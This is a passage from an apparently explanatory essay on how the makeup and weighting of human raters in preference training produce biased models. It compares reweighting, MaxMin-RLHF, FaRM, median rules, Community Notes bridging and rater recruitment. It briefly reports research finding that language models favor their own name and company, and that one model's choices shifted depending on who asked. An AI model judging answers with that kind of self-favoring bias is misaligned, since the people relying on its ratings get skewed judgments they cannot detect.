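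The country comparisons are more relevant to the conjecture about raters. On matters of taste, models from France, China and the United States (Mistral Small 4, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) all leaned toward poorer countries, so the bias did not simply follow the developer's nationality. All five models moved toward poorer countries when writing a video script and toward richer ones when asked the question directly. A fixed bonus for the raters' own countries wouldn't change direction with the task. Trhlik and colleagues think the effect comes from pretraining, because different kinds of text express different values. This is plausible, though raters who judged several kinds of task could also have taught a model different habits for each.

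Newer models have replaced the ones in their audit, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at least one finding suggests that the problem continued. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model's choices shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though only on a narrow set of questions about AI welfare.

### Tracing a skew to its source

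Suppose an audit finds that a city's chatbot recommends the pro-eastern road budget 60% of the time when the two budgets are equally good. Eastern raters may have caused this preference, but the same 60% could also result from training on more text sympathetic to the east, on example answers that favored the east, or on another AI model's judgments, or from the company's instructions to put the east first.

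Testing the model before and after preference training would help narrow down the cause. If the language model already picked the pro-eastern budget 60% of the time before anyone rated its answers, we wouldn't need the ratings to explain the result. Kumar and colleagues made this kind of comparison, and Hu and colleagues made a rougher one. Outside researchers usually can't do this for the leading chatbots because companies don't release the earlier versions.

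Even if the skew appeared only after preference training, the raters might be impartial. The language model may know more about the east and therefore write better pro-eastern answers. Raters who judge only quality would then pick those answers more often, and the reward model could learn to favor anything that helps the east, even when a pro-western answer is just as good. To rule this out, an auditor would need both the original preference pairs and a record of each rater's group.

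An audit that finds no skew doesn't show that the raters were impartial either. If pretraining had left the model with a lean of 0.30 toward the west and mostly eastern raters added 0.30 toward the east, the finished model would look neutral. A company that replaced those raters with impartial ones would release a model that favored the west.

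## Reweighting and other ways of combining ratings

If a model favors the east because most of its raters live there, the simplest remedy is to give western raters' choices more weight. Suppose 100 people rate the two road budgets, 80 from the east and 20 from the west. A developer who multiplies each eastern choice by 0.625 and each western choice by 2.5 gives both districts a total weight of 50. Training is otherwise unchanged, but each western choice now affects the scores four times as much as an eastern one.

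### Representative weights and equal weights

Pollsters use weights to make a sample match a population, and developers can do the same with raters. If 95% of the raters are eastern but only 80% of the city is, weighting the raters to match the city reduces the learned gap from 0.45 to 0.30 (with b = 0.5 and equally good answers, as before). These weights can't reduce the gap further because the city itself has an eastern majority that favors the east. Giving the two districts equal total weight brings the gap to zero.

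Neither weighting helps people who have no raters in the pool. Suppose a southern district with no raters also needs road money, and raters are neutral between districts other than their own. When an answer that helps the east competes with an equally good one that helps the south, eastern raters pick the eastern answer 62.2% of the time and western raters pick it 50% of the time. With equal weights, the eastern answer's share is 0.5 × 0.622 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.561, so the southern answer loses by about 0.25 in log-odds. It loses to an answer that helps the west by the same amount.

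| Weights | Answers compared | Share for the first answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% east, 20% west | East and west | 57.3% | 0.30 |
| 50% east, 50% west | East and west | 50.0% | 0 |
| 50% east, 50% west | East and south | 56.1% | 0.25 |

A representative model reflects what the population wants, including its favoritism, while an impartial model gives equally good answers equal scores, whoever benefits. In Coyne's terms, a gap of 0.30 may be legitimate if raters have authority, but it is an error if they supply evidence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for a representative model. It infers how preferences are distributed in the population from the comparisons, without knowing anyone's group, and trains the model to reflect that distribution.

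Equal weights produce an impartial result only if both groups are equally biased. If b is 0.5 in the east and 0.1 in the west, a gap of 0.20 remains. Equal weights do preserve most of any real difference in quality. If A is better by 0.30 and both groups have a b of 0.5, the learned gap is 0.28.

Unequal weights also make the results less precise. With weights of 0.625 and 2.5, the 100 raters give results about as precise as 64 equally weighted raters would. If only five of the 100 were western, that number would fall to 19, and a few westerners with unusual preferences could decide the outcome. Ali and colleagues got their best results by keeping every rating instead of a majority label. This avoids one source of amplification but doesn't change each group's share of the pool.

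### Protecting the worst-served group

Fixed weights correct for a group's size, but a model may also serve a group badly because that group's preferences are harder to learn. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method that adjusts the weights during training. The method multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × loss), where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the group's choices, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.6 and 0.8, a step size of 1 changes their weights to 45% and 55%.

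In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues' method protected the worst-off group better than equal weighting did, particularly when the groups differed in both size and preferences. They also trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and the method improved accuracy for the country the model predicted worst. The two worst-predicted countries were apparently Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India and China, so a shortage of data can't have been the main problem. When groups are balanced and equally easy to learn, the method has no significant advantage over ordinary training.

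This balances favoritism without removing it. The researchers add the rater's group to each prompt, so a single model could learn to favor the east by 0.5 for eastern users and the west by 0.5 for western users. That model would predict both groups equally well and would have its own match effect. The method can also give extra weight to a group whose loss is high because its members choose erratically, and the extra weight won't lower that loss.

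*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method for datasets that don't record raters' groups. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the reward model that gives the language model the lowest average score and trains the language model to raise that score.

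The MaxMin-RLHF paper first tested its method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which wrote movie reviews for simulated raters. Eighty percent of the raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. This is encouraging, but a review can easily be positive and short, whereas the two districts compete for the same money.

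The larger experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. As one group grew from half the raters to ten times the size of the other, an ordinary reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, so it usually preferred the response the minority had rejected. A language model trained with that reward model beat the starting model 45% of the time by the minority's standard, compared with 60% for MaxMin-RLHF. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

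In the road budget example, a max-min rule can favor the district with the milder preference. Suppose easterners score A at 0.5 and B at 0, while westerners, who badly need a safe road, score B at 2.0 and A at 0. If the model gives A with probability p, the average score is 0.5 × p in the east and 2.0 × (1 − p) in the west. Ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lower of the two averages is highest when they are equal, at p = 0.8, so the model gives the east's preferred answer 80% of the time.

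Even that depends on where zero is set for each group, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every western score would not change any predicted choice, but the east would then always look worse off, so the model would give A every time. Developers who use a max-min rule need to justify where they set zero for each group.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found a more practical weakness in MaxMin-RLHF. The method served the minority worse as its share fell, and needed a share of about 20% to bring it near parity with the majority. MaxMin-RLHF trains each group's reward model only on that group's data, so its estimate of what a small group wants is poor. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns a set of common features from everyone's ratings, and uses each group's own ratings only to decide how much each feature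 matters to that group. This raised win rates by up to 20%.

Most of these tests still use artificial raters. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) programs three groups of 20 raters to prefer concise, detailed or technical answers, and makes each group 80% or 85% consistent. Real raters' preferences are less orderly, so a clustering method might separate people by whether they like long or short answers and miss the division between the two districts.

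Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices to calculate the effects of different rules, without training a chatbot with each one. They proved that guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare, including the max-min level, is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. They also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Under ordinary RLHF, some of these people would do worse than if the model chose at random. A guaranteed minimum prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. The guarantee protects people whether they object to a response out of group loyalty or for a better reason.

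### Choosing a jury, or correcting the scores

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that makes the choice of weights explicit. A developer decides how many seats on an imaginary jury go to people with particular characteristics. A model trained on individual raters' past labels predicts how each rater would judge a new case. The system repeatedly draws jurors to fill the seats, averages each jury's predicted verdicts, and reports the median of those averages.

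The median limits the effect of an unusual draw, but not of a bias that most jurors share. With ten eastern and two western jurors who each favor their own district by 0.5, the average verdict favors the east by 0.33. With six of each, it favors neither. Jury learning therefore normally offsets one group's favoritism with the other's, as equal weighting does. A developer could remove the favoritism by filling every seat with people from elsewhere, if the dataset includes any. Those jurors would also be impartial toward the south, but they would lack local knowledge, such as that the clinic road floods.

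*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to reward models. It represents each rater's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, and later fills a jury with these personalized models. If one of the shared functions happened to capture "helps the east", the weights would show which raters have that preference, but not why they have it.

All of these methods change whose judgments count. Li and colleagues, who audited nine reward models, proposed correcting the scores directly. Their method, FaRM, takes pairs of answers written from the perspectives of different groups, such as an American and a Latin American, and retrains the reward model to minimize

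(1 − λ) × (difference between the two scores)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

The reward model is unchanged when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 it can achieve a perfect result by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless. The researchers tried several values in between and reported the one that performed best on the test data, so the published results are probably somewhat better than the method would achieve on new data.

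The average gap in agreement between demographic groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for one small reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for another. The researchers report that the models lost about 8% of their general ability to pick good responses. One model's reasoning score, for example, fell from 94.5 to 86.1 out of 100.

Some of the improvement in fairness may come from that loss. A reward model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time and have no disparity. But if the disparities had shrunk only in proportion to the models' advantage over guessing, they would have fallen by about 20% to 30%. They fell by more than 40%, so FaRM probably reduced bias as well.

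FaRM would push the scores of A and B together if it were applied to the road budget. This would remove learned favoritism, but also any advantage A has from being the better plan. The test pairs had the same problem, because they may have differed in quality. Using identical texts with the district names swapped would be safer.

### Rules that resist exaggeration

Raters who care about the result have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and giving their ratings extra weight strengthens that incentive. A rule for combining ratings is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they prefer by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

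They propose a rule that estimates a separate reward function for each rater, with a weight for each feature of a response, and takes the median weight for each feature across raters. It then chooses the model behavior that does best under a cautious estimate of those medians. Suppose five raters give the feature "helps the east" weights of −0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. The median is 0.1. If the last rater claimed a weight of 50 instead, the median would still be 0.1, but the mean would rise from 0.12 to about 10.

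The median can still favor one group, however. In the 80/20 pool, where every rater favors their own district by 0.5, the median weight on "helps the east" is 0.5, worse than the gap of 0.30 from ordinary pooling. The median does much better when favoritism is concentrated in a few raters. In the earlier example where one rater in four has a b of 2.0 and the rest have none, the median is zero, compared with a gap of 0.23 from ordinary pooling.

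The rule is only approximately strategyproof because it has to estimate each rater's preferences from limited data. A rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons the rater makes, so four times as many comparisons would halve the limit. The limit also depends on how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviors. The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently of the others.

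Honest raters pay for this protection with a less accurate result. Leaving out constants and some smaller terms, the shortfall from the best achievable average welfare is at most

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where k is the number of raters. Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second unless n grows faster than k². For 100 raters, this suggests well over 10,000 comparisons from each, far more than a typical rater makes. The formula is an upper bound, so the rule might perform better in practice, but the analysis is purely theoretical.

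Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without extra assumptions, any exactly strategyproof method with k raters can do at least k times worse than the best possible model. With 100 raters, it might achieve only 1% of the possible welfare. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

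The median has a further problem when raters give feedback repeatedly. In Hao and Duan's model, raters want as much influence as possible over time, and under a median rule they all end up reporting the same number, whatever they believe. Hao and Duan instead reduce a rater's weight whenever their prediction differs from what customers turn out to prefer. Raters then do best by being honest, and in simulations the most accurate rater gains the most influence. But if most of the customers live in the east, a western rater would lose influence for being impartial.

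Ordinary RLHF already has some protection against exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved in 2026 that, under certain assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and following that rater's choice. As raters become more consistent, this approaches a strategyproof vote on every question, because a perfectly consistent rater who prefers A already picks it every time and can't exaggerate further. A rater with a mild preference who picks A 62% of the time could still exaggerate by picking it every time.

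The proof assumes that the model chooses between two responses at a time, picking each about as often as raters would, on the same mix of questions. The earlier example, in which eastern raters gained by pretending to prefer B to C, doesn't contradict the proof because the highest-scoring of three answers won there. The more strongly training concentrates on the top response, the less the result applies.

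A strategyproof vote can also be very unfair. If all 80 eastern raters consistently pick A, the model gives A 80% of the time, compared with 57% when they are less consistent. A vote ignores how strongly people feel, so when a majority with a weak preference outvotes a minority with a very strong one, the loss in welfare has no upper limit. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

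### Community Notes

The best-tested system for combining partisan ratings comes from social media. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it highly. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, describe the formula:

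predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n, and their product is positive when the two agree. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness apart from viewpoint. The algorithm estimates all of these values from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

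Suppose 80% of raters are on the left and 20% are on the right. On the first note, 90% of raters on the left and 20% on the right give a helpful rating. On the second, 70% on the left and 65% on the right do. The first note has the higher overall average, 76% against 69%. But if the two groups are equally far from the center, viewpoint explains most of the first note's support. Removing the effect of viewpoint gives the first note 55% and the second 67.5%, so the second does better.

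In the match-effect table's terms, i_u is strictness, f_u × f_n is the match effect and i_n is quality. If the two camps were easterners and westerners, the viewpoint term f_u × f_n would account for their opposite preferences, and A would have no advantage even if 80% of raters were eastern. This approach, which researchers call bridging, therefore estimates favoritism and discards it. It still has to assume where neutrality lies between the camps, just as equal weighting assumes that both groups are equally biased.

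The method works only for the division it detects. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X represents viewpoint on a single dimension to avoid overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern. If that dimension is left versus right and both camps are mostly easterners, pro-eastern favoritism will look like agreement between left and right. Bridging also discards knowledge that only one side has. If only easterners know about the flooded road, their ratings of a note about it will look partisan.

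Partisanship affects what people rate as well as how they rate it. According to research that Wojcik and colleagues cite, contributors tend to rate content from the opposing political side and leave content from their own side unrated. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites the same tendency in flagging posts. A plain average would therefore give too much weight to the political opponents of a note's author. Bridging can adjust for the opponents' viewpoint, but it can't supply the missing ratings from the author's allies.

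The notes that X does publish seem to be good. In survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, people across the political spectrum found the selected notes helpful, and the notes made readers less likely to believe misleading claims. Studies that Laprevotte reviews found that notes cut resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, and that medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

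But X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, and these appear on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted the algorithm in 2025, publishes 6%. One reason is that the algorithm is designed to be cautious, in effect starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear, so if its real ratings average 0.50 after the adjustments for rater and viewpoint, it needs 36 of them. Laprevotte finds that a third of the unpublished notes that pass the other main tests would eventually qualify if they kept getting similar ratings, but many stop getting ratings within a day.

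Caution also makes sabotage possible. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress notes they disliked. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once it has broader support and weaker opposition than several notes that X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to those X published, and independent raters judged the added notes about as helpful as those that only X's algorithm selected.

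A developer training a reward model wouldn't need a publication threshold, since each response's i_n could serve as its score. Getting enough overlap between raters would be harder. Bridging needs several people from each side to rate the same response, and each person to rate enough responses to reveal a viewpoint, so it can't be used on preference datasets with one rater per pair.

### Deciding which groups to balance

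Most preference datasets don't record who the raters are, so developers can't weight raters by group. Clustering and bridging don't need demographic data, but they find the divisions that best explain the ratings, which may not be the ones a developer is worried about. FaRM doesn't need information about raters, but somebody has to label or write the answers for each group.

Even with full records, dividing raters by several attributes at once quickly makes the groups too small. Two genders, five age bands, six ethnicities and eight religions make 480 combinations, so 1,000 raters would average about two per combination. Weighting by one attribute at a time avoids this but can skew another. Suppose 8 of the 80 eastern raters and 12 of the 20 western raters are Muslim. Giving the two districts equal weight raises the Muslim share of the total from 20% to 35%. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees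 for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) seeks a guarantee for each group on a given list, even when people belong to several groups.

Someone still has to write the list of districts, and the list affects the result. If the developer splits the east into northeast and southeast and gives the three districts equal weight, easterners have two-thirds of the total weight. As long as they still favor the east as a whole, the gap rises from zero back to 0.16.

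*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lets developers assign priorities to groups before collecting ratings and use them to decide whom to ask. A second setting controls how strongly the method protects the worst-off. At its extreme, the priorities no longer matter and the method becomes a max-min rule. Developers must choose both settings on ethical grounds, because the mathematics doesn't determine them. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF also involves such a choice, because choosing who enters the rating pool already sets the weights.

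## Recruiting a more diverse pool of raters

Reweighting can make 20 western raters count as much as 80 eastern ones, but it can't represent the southern district, which has no raters, so a developer has to recruit some there. Recruiting also balances the east and west more precisely, because 50 western raters reveal more about western preferences than 20 whose choices each count for more. How much a developer could gain from recruiting depends on who its current raters are, and companies have published little about that.

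### Who the raters are

OpenAI's early papers are unusual in describing their raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a survey of 21 raters, who had a range of nationalities but skewed white and American. The researchers wrote that a model's raters should include members of the groups it will affect.

The InstructGPT raters were a different mix. Of the 19 who answered the survey in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, though 22% is only four people. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and almost 90% had a university degree. OpenAI said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about. That question selects people who say they know about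 a group, whether or not they belong to it.

More recent documents contain less information about raters. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models, and found few details on how they select raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the questions and the list of companies had changed. One question covers where data workers live, how companies pay them and what protections they have. None covers their religion, politics or ethnicity, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing any of these.

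Companies have been more open about people they consult for special projects. In August 2025 OpenAI described about 1,000 people in 19 countries who had reviewed its models' behavior on questions of values, all of whom had to be able to read English. In January 2026 it released another dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which pairs a crowd's preferences on contested prompts with written criteria that help explain them. The chip company NVIDIA has also released preference data, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) reports that the annotators came from more than 80 countries. But no leading developer appears to have published the nationalities, religions and politics of the people whose ratings trained its current chatbots.

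Academic researchers have gone further. To build PRISM, a dataset that several audits relied on, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked every rating to a profile of the rater. They matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to census data on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies with quotas, so that the countries with the most online workers would not dominate. The pool still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. The two census samples add to the Western skew, because each needed at least 300 people to be representative.

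*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, which provides some of the overlap between raters that bridging methods need. The dataset has no national sample from Africa, East Asia or the Middle East, and a pool balanced by ethnicity can still be unbalanced by religion or political party.

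Recruiting large numbers of people is feasible, at least in rich countries. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK compared 28 models.

### What mixing does to favoritism

Recruiting a more diverse pool doesn't make any individual rater less biased. An even split between raters from the east and west removes the learned gap only because the two groups' favoritism cancels out.

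The southern district needs its own raters for the same reason. When an answer that helps the east competes with an equally good one that helps the south, the result depends on how many southerners there are (each rater again favors their own district by 0.5):

| Raters from east, west and south | Share for the eastern answer | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 56.1% | 0.25 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
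| One-third each | 50.0% | 0 |

A few southern raters therefore help only a little, but one new member can have a much larger effect in groups that meet and decide together.

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examines felony trials in two Florida counties. Chance largely determined whether the pool of potential jurors included anyone Black. Juries from all-white pools convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants. When the pool had at least one Black member, the rates were 71% and 73%.

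Chance should have made the cases similar for both kinds of pool, so the 17-point change in the gap is good evidence that the pool's makeup affected the verdicts. White defendants' conviction rate rose by seven points, which suggests that part of the original gap came from leniency toward them. Equal conviction rates don't prove the verdicts were right, however, since the evidence against Black and white defendants may have differed in strength.

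The Black member of the pool did not have to serve on the jury, because lawyers question the pool and remove some people before the trial. Having a Black person in the pool can change whom else the lawyers remove. If that person does serve, the other jurors can't simply outvote them when the verdict must be unanimous, and may argue more carefully in their presence.

Adding members of a group to a committee does not always help candidates from that group. In *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017) examined about 100,000 applications for professorships in Italy and Spain, where the authorities picked some 8,000 evaluators at random. Committees with more women did not approve more or better female candidates. The individual votes suggest two reasons: female evaluators were not significantly more favorable to women than male evaluators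 were, and the men became less favorable to women once a woman joined the committee.

de Laat, in *Does the gender composition of scientific committees matter?*, a research brief on the study, warns that men on mixed committees may leave concerns about fairness to the women. An article from the American Economic Association adds that requiring women on every committee may only take up the time of leading female academics.

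Both studies measured how people affect one another's decisions, but most AI raters work alone and don't know who else is in the pool. A new rater therefore changes only their own share of the choices. If a developer replaced one in ten members of an all-eastern pool with a westerner, the learned gap would fall from 0.50 to 0.40. By contrast, a single Black person in a Florida jury pool was enough to close the whole gap. Adding a woman to such a pool of AI raters also can't make the men in it harsher toward women, because they don't know she has joined.

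The female evaluators' own votes are more relevant to rating AI outputs. Adding members of a group offsets favoritism only if the new members favor that group, and on average these women did not favor other women. The exam graders at Maastricht did not favor their own gender either, so balancing a pool by gender may offset favoritism less than balancing it by nationality.

Developers could ask raters to discuss their answers before choosing. An eastern rater could then tell the others about the flooded clinic road, but a confident majority could also talk the minority out of its view.

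### Knowledge that only some raters have

Mixing raters dilutes knowledge just as it dilutes favoritism. Suppose nobody favors their own district, but only easterners know about the flooded road, which makes the pro-eastern answer better by 0.5. In an evenly split pool, easterners pick that answer 62.2% of the time and westerners 50% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of 0.25, half the true advantage. If only 20% of the raters were eastern, it would learn a gap of 0.10.

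A varied pool makes it more likely that some rater knows the clinic road floods every winter, but averaging the choices gives that rater's choice no more weight than anyone else's. Written explanations could preserve more of the information. A developer who read about the flooding could check the claim and tell every rater. Raters explained their choices in 44% of the Community Alignment annotations, and CoVal's written criteria serve a similar purpose. Explanations aren't always reliable, though, since many people in Wu's experiment explained why they had chosen a response they had actually rejected.

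Coyne argues that developers should select raters, instruct them and combine their ratings in ways that fit the raters' role, such as supplying evidence or exercising authority. A developer who recruits raters with a range of experience and then takes a simple average of their ratings may get neither good evidence nor a fair vote.

### Biases that a varied pool leaves in place

A varied pool of raters can't cancel a bias that all of them share, such as favoritism toward people from a higher-status eastern district. People who sign up for online rating work may also have traits in common, whichever of the developer's balanced groups they belong to. If all the raters are young, balancing the pool by district won't reduce favoritism toward the young. PRISM's raters come from many countries, but they all speak English and use the internet.

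Careless raters can also err in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated inconsistently gave lower harm scores on average, so adding more of them would not cancel out the error.

Some groups are very hard to recruit. PRISM could open a national study only where the recruitment platform had more than one eligible worker. Quotas can't reach people who have no internet access or can't read the language of the task. Even when a developer finds a few members of a small group, those who take online rating jobs may be younger and more educated than the rest. Giving their choices extra weight would then amplify the views of an unrepresentative subset.

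Even an ideal pool of raters can only express preferences among the responses it is shown. If a chatbot writes four road budgets that all give the east $600,000, western raters can pick the clearest one but can't ask for a different split.

Zhang and colleagues show that this is a practical problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries, using nationally representative samples. For everyday prompts, participants chose among responses that ranged from more religious and traditional to more secular, and from emphasizing individual autonomy to emphasizing economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country.

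The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned toward secular values and autonomy, and the range of values they covered matched only 41% of participants' preferences. A typical model's set of four answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Training on such answers, including PRISM's, largely failed to teach models the missing preferences.

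Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a response emphasizing security rose from 30% to 53%. Using this method with one model worked much better for training than drawing ordinary responses from all 21 models. GPT-4o classified the responses with an accuracy of 80% to 91%, depending on the language and the values, but these differences are too large for its mistakes to explain.

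More varied responses also give raters more opportunity to favor their own group. Raters can't favor their own district when every budget treats the districts alike. But when one budget clearly helps the east and another the west, western raters can show that they need a safe road, and they can also choose the western budget out of loyalty. A developer who varies the responses therefore has more reason to balance the pool of raters.

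### Language models as substitutes for missing raters

A developer who can't find southern raters might tell a language model to answer as a southerner. This is cheap and would fill any quota, but it helps only if the model's judgments match those of real southerners.

Giorgi and colleagues used the Berkeley hate speech corpus to test whether a model could simulate raters from different groups. For each of the roughly 136,000 labels, they gave a model called Solar the rater's recorded age, race, religion and other traits, and asked it to label the same post. Labels from real rater groups differed significantly in 46% of the pairings of a rater group with a target group, compared with only 3% for the simulated groups.

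In 36 pairings, both the real and the simulated raters showed a significant difference. The correlation between their intensity scores (how one-sided the disagreements were) was −0.11, so the way real raters leaned barely predicted how simulated raters leaned. Three other models gave similarly weak correlations, though with only 36 pairings, a modest true correlation is still possible. Real and simulated raters did agree in some pairings. For example, men in both groups were stricter than others about posts that targeted gay people.

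In a broader test in September 2026, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini) compared how 23 open models and real demographic groups rated short texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Without any instruction about identity, the models matched white and college-educated raters best.

Telling base models which group to represent made them more accurate, on average, for every group. Doing the same with instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use as judges, slightly improved accuracy for white people and men but reduced it for women and for Black and Asian people. The worst results were for offensiveness, where the match with Black raters fell by the equivalent of moving 30% of the ratings one step in the wrong direction on the five-point scale.

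The models exaggerated some differences and invented others. These are three of the clearest cases, in points on the five-point scale:

| Group and task | Real raters, compared with the average | Instruction-tuned models, after being told to answer as the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.11 | +0.12 |

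Real women rated offensiveness almost exactly like everyone else, but the models simulated them as more easily offended. A developer who added simulated women to a pool would therefore introduce a difference between the sexes that the real raters did not show.

The texts were all in English. Each had only about six human ratings, so the figures for individual groups are rough. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and the leading chatbots may do better, but among the models tested, larger ones did not respond more accurately to the instruction.

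Language models can also favor something like an in-group of their own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of good and bad words and asked them to pair each word with one of two model names. In ChatGPT's web interface, GPT-4o paired "GPT" with the good words and "Gemini" with the bad ones 98% of the time. Through the developer interface, where the model apparently wasn't told its name, the figure was 53%, about chance. It rose to 94% when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

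The researchers found such preferences in eight models. The preferences extended to the models' companies and chief executives, and affected how the models judged job candidates and AI technologies. Near-unanimous pairings don't necessarily show a strong preference, because the task forces a choice and a slight preference may decide every word. But AI raters that compare answers about AI companies have a possible conflict of interest that most human raters don't. Using a thousand copies of the same model would not reduce this conflict, since all the copies share it, but mixing models from rival companies might, for the same reason that mixing easterners and westerners does.

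These preferences followed whatever identity the researchers assigned. A model told that it lives in the eastern district might therefore favor that district more than its real residents do, although Lehr and colleagues assigned the models only the identities of other AI systems. To check, a developer would still have to recruit at least some real residents and compare their match effect with that of the simulated ones.

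## Instructing raters to be impartial, or hiding who benefits

Weighting and recruiting leave each rater's favoritism in place and rely on opposite leanings to cancel. A developer could instead try to collect less biased choices to begin with. In the road-budget example, there are four ways to do this:

| Intervention | What the developer does | Does the rater know which district benefits? |
|---|---|---|
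| Instruct | Asks for the fairer split | Yes |
| Warn | Says that raters tend to favor their own district | Yes |
| Imagine | Asks raters to pretend they don't know where they live | Yes |
| Withhold | Replaces the districts' names with neutral labels | Only by guessing |

The first three work only if raters can set aside something they know, and they may manage this only partly. Suppose an instruction halves the favoritism term b from 0.5 to 0.25 in the pool that is 80% eastern. The learned gap also halves, from 0.30 to 0.15. But with a β of 0.1, the trained model still gives the pro-eastern answer 82% of the time, down from 95%.

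An instruction to be impartial can increase the bias the model learns if only one group follows it. If the eastern raters in an evenly split pool become impartial and the western raters don't, nothing cancels the western raters' favoritism, and the model learns a gap of about 0.25 in favor of the west.

### Asking for fairness and warning about bias

Asking people to be fair often does little to reduce their bias. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people with strong views on the death penalty evaluated research on both sides of the question. The researchers asked some of them to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this did not reduce their preference for research that supported their views. The researchers told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way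 if it had found the opposite, and this eliminated their bias.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) cites that second result among several showing that people judge better when they have to consider counterarguments. The researchers tested the idea with the motorcycle lawsuit described earlier, in which plaintiffs expected a larger award than defendants did. In previous work, members of the same team had only told participants about this bias, which changed neither its size nor how often the two sides settled. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

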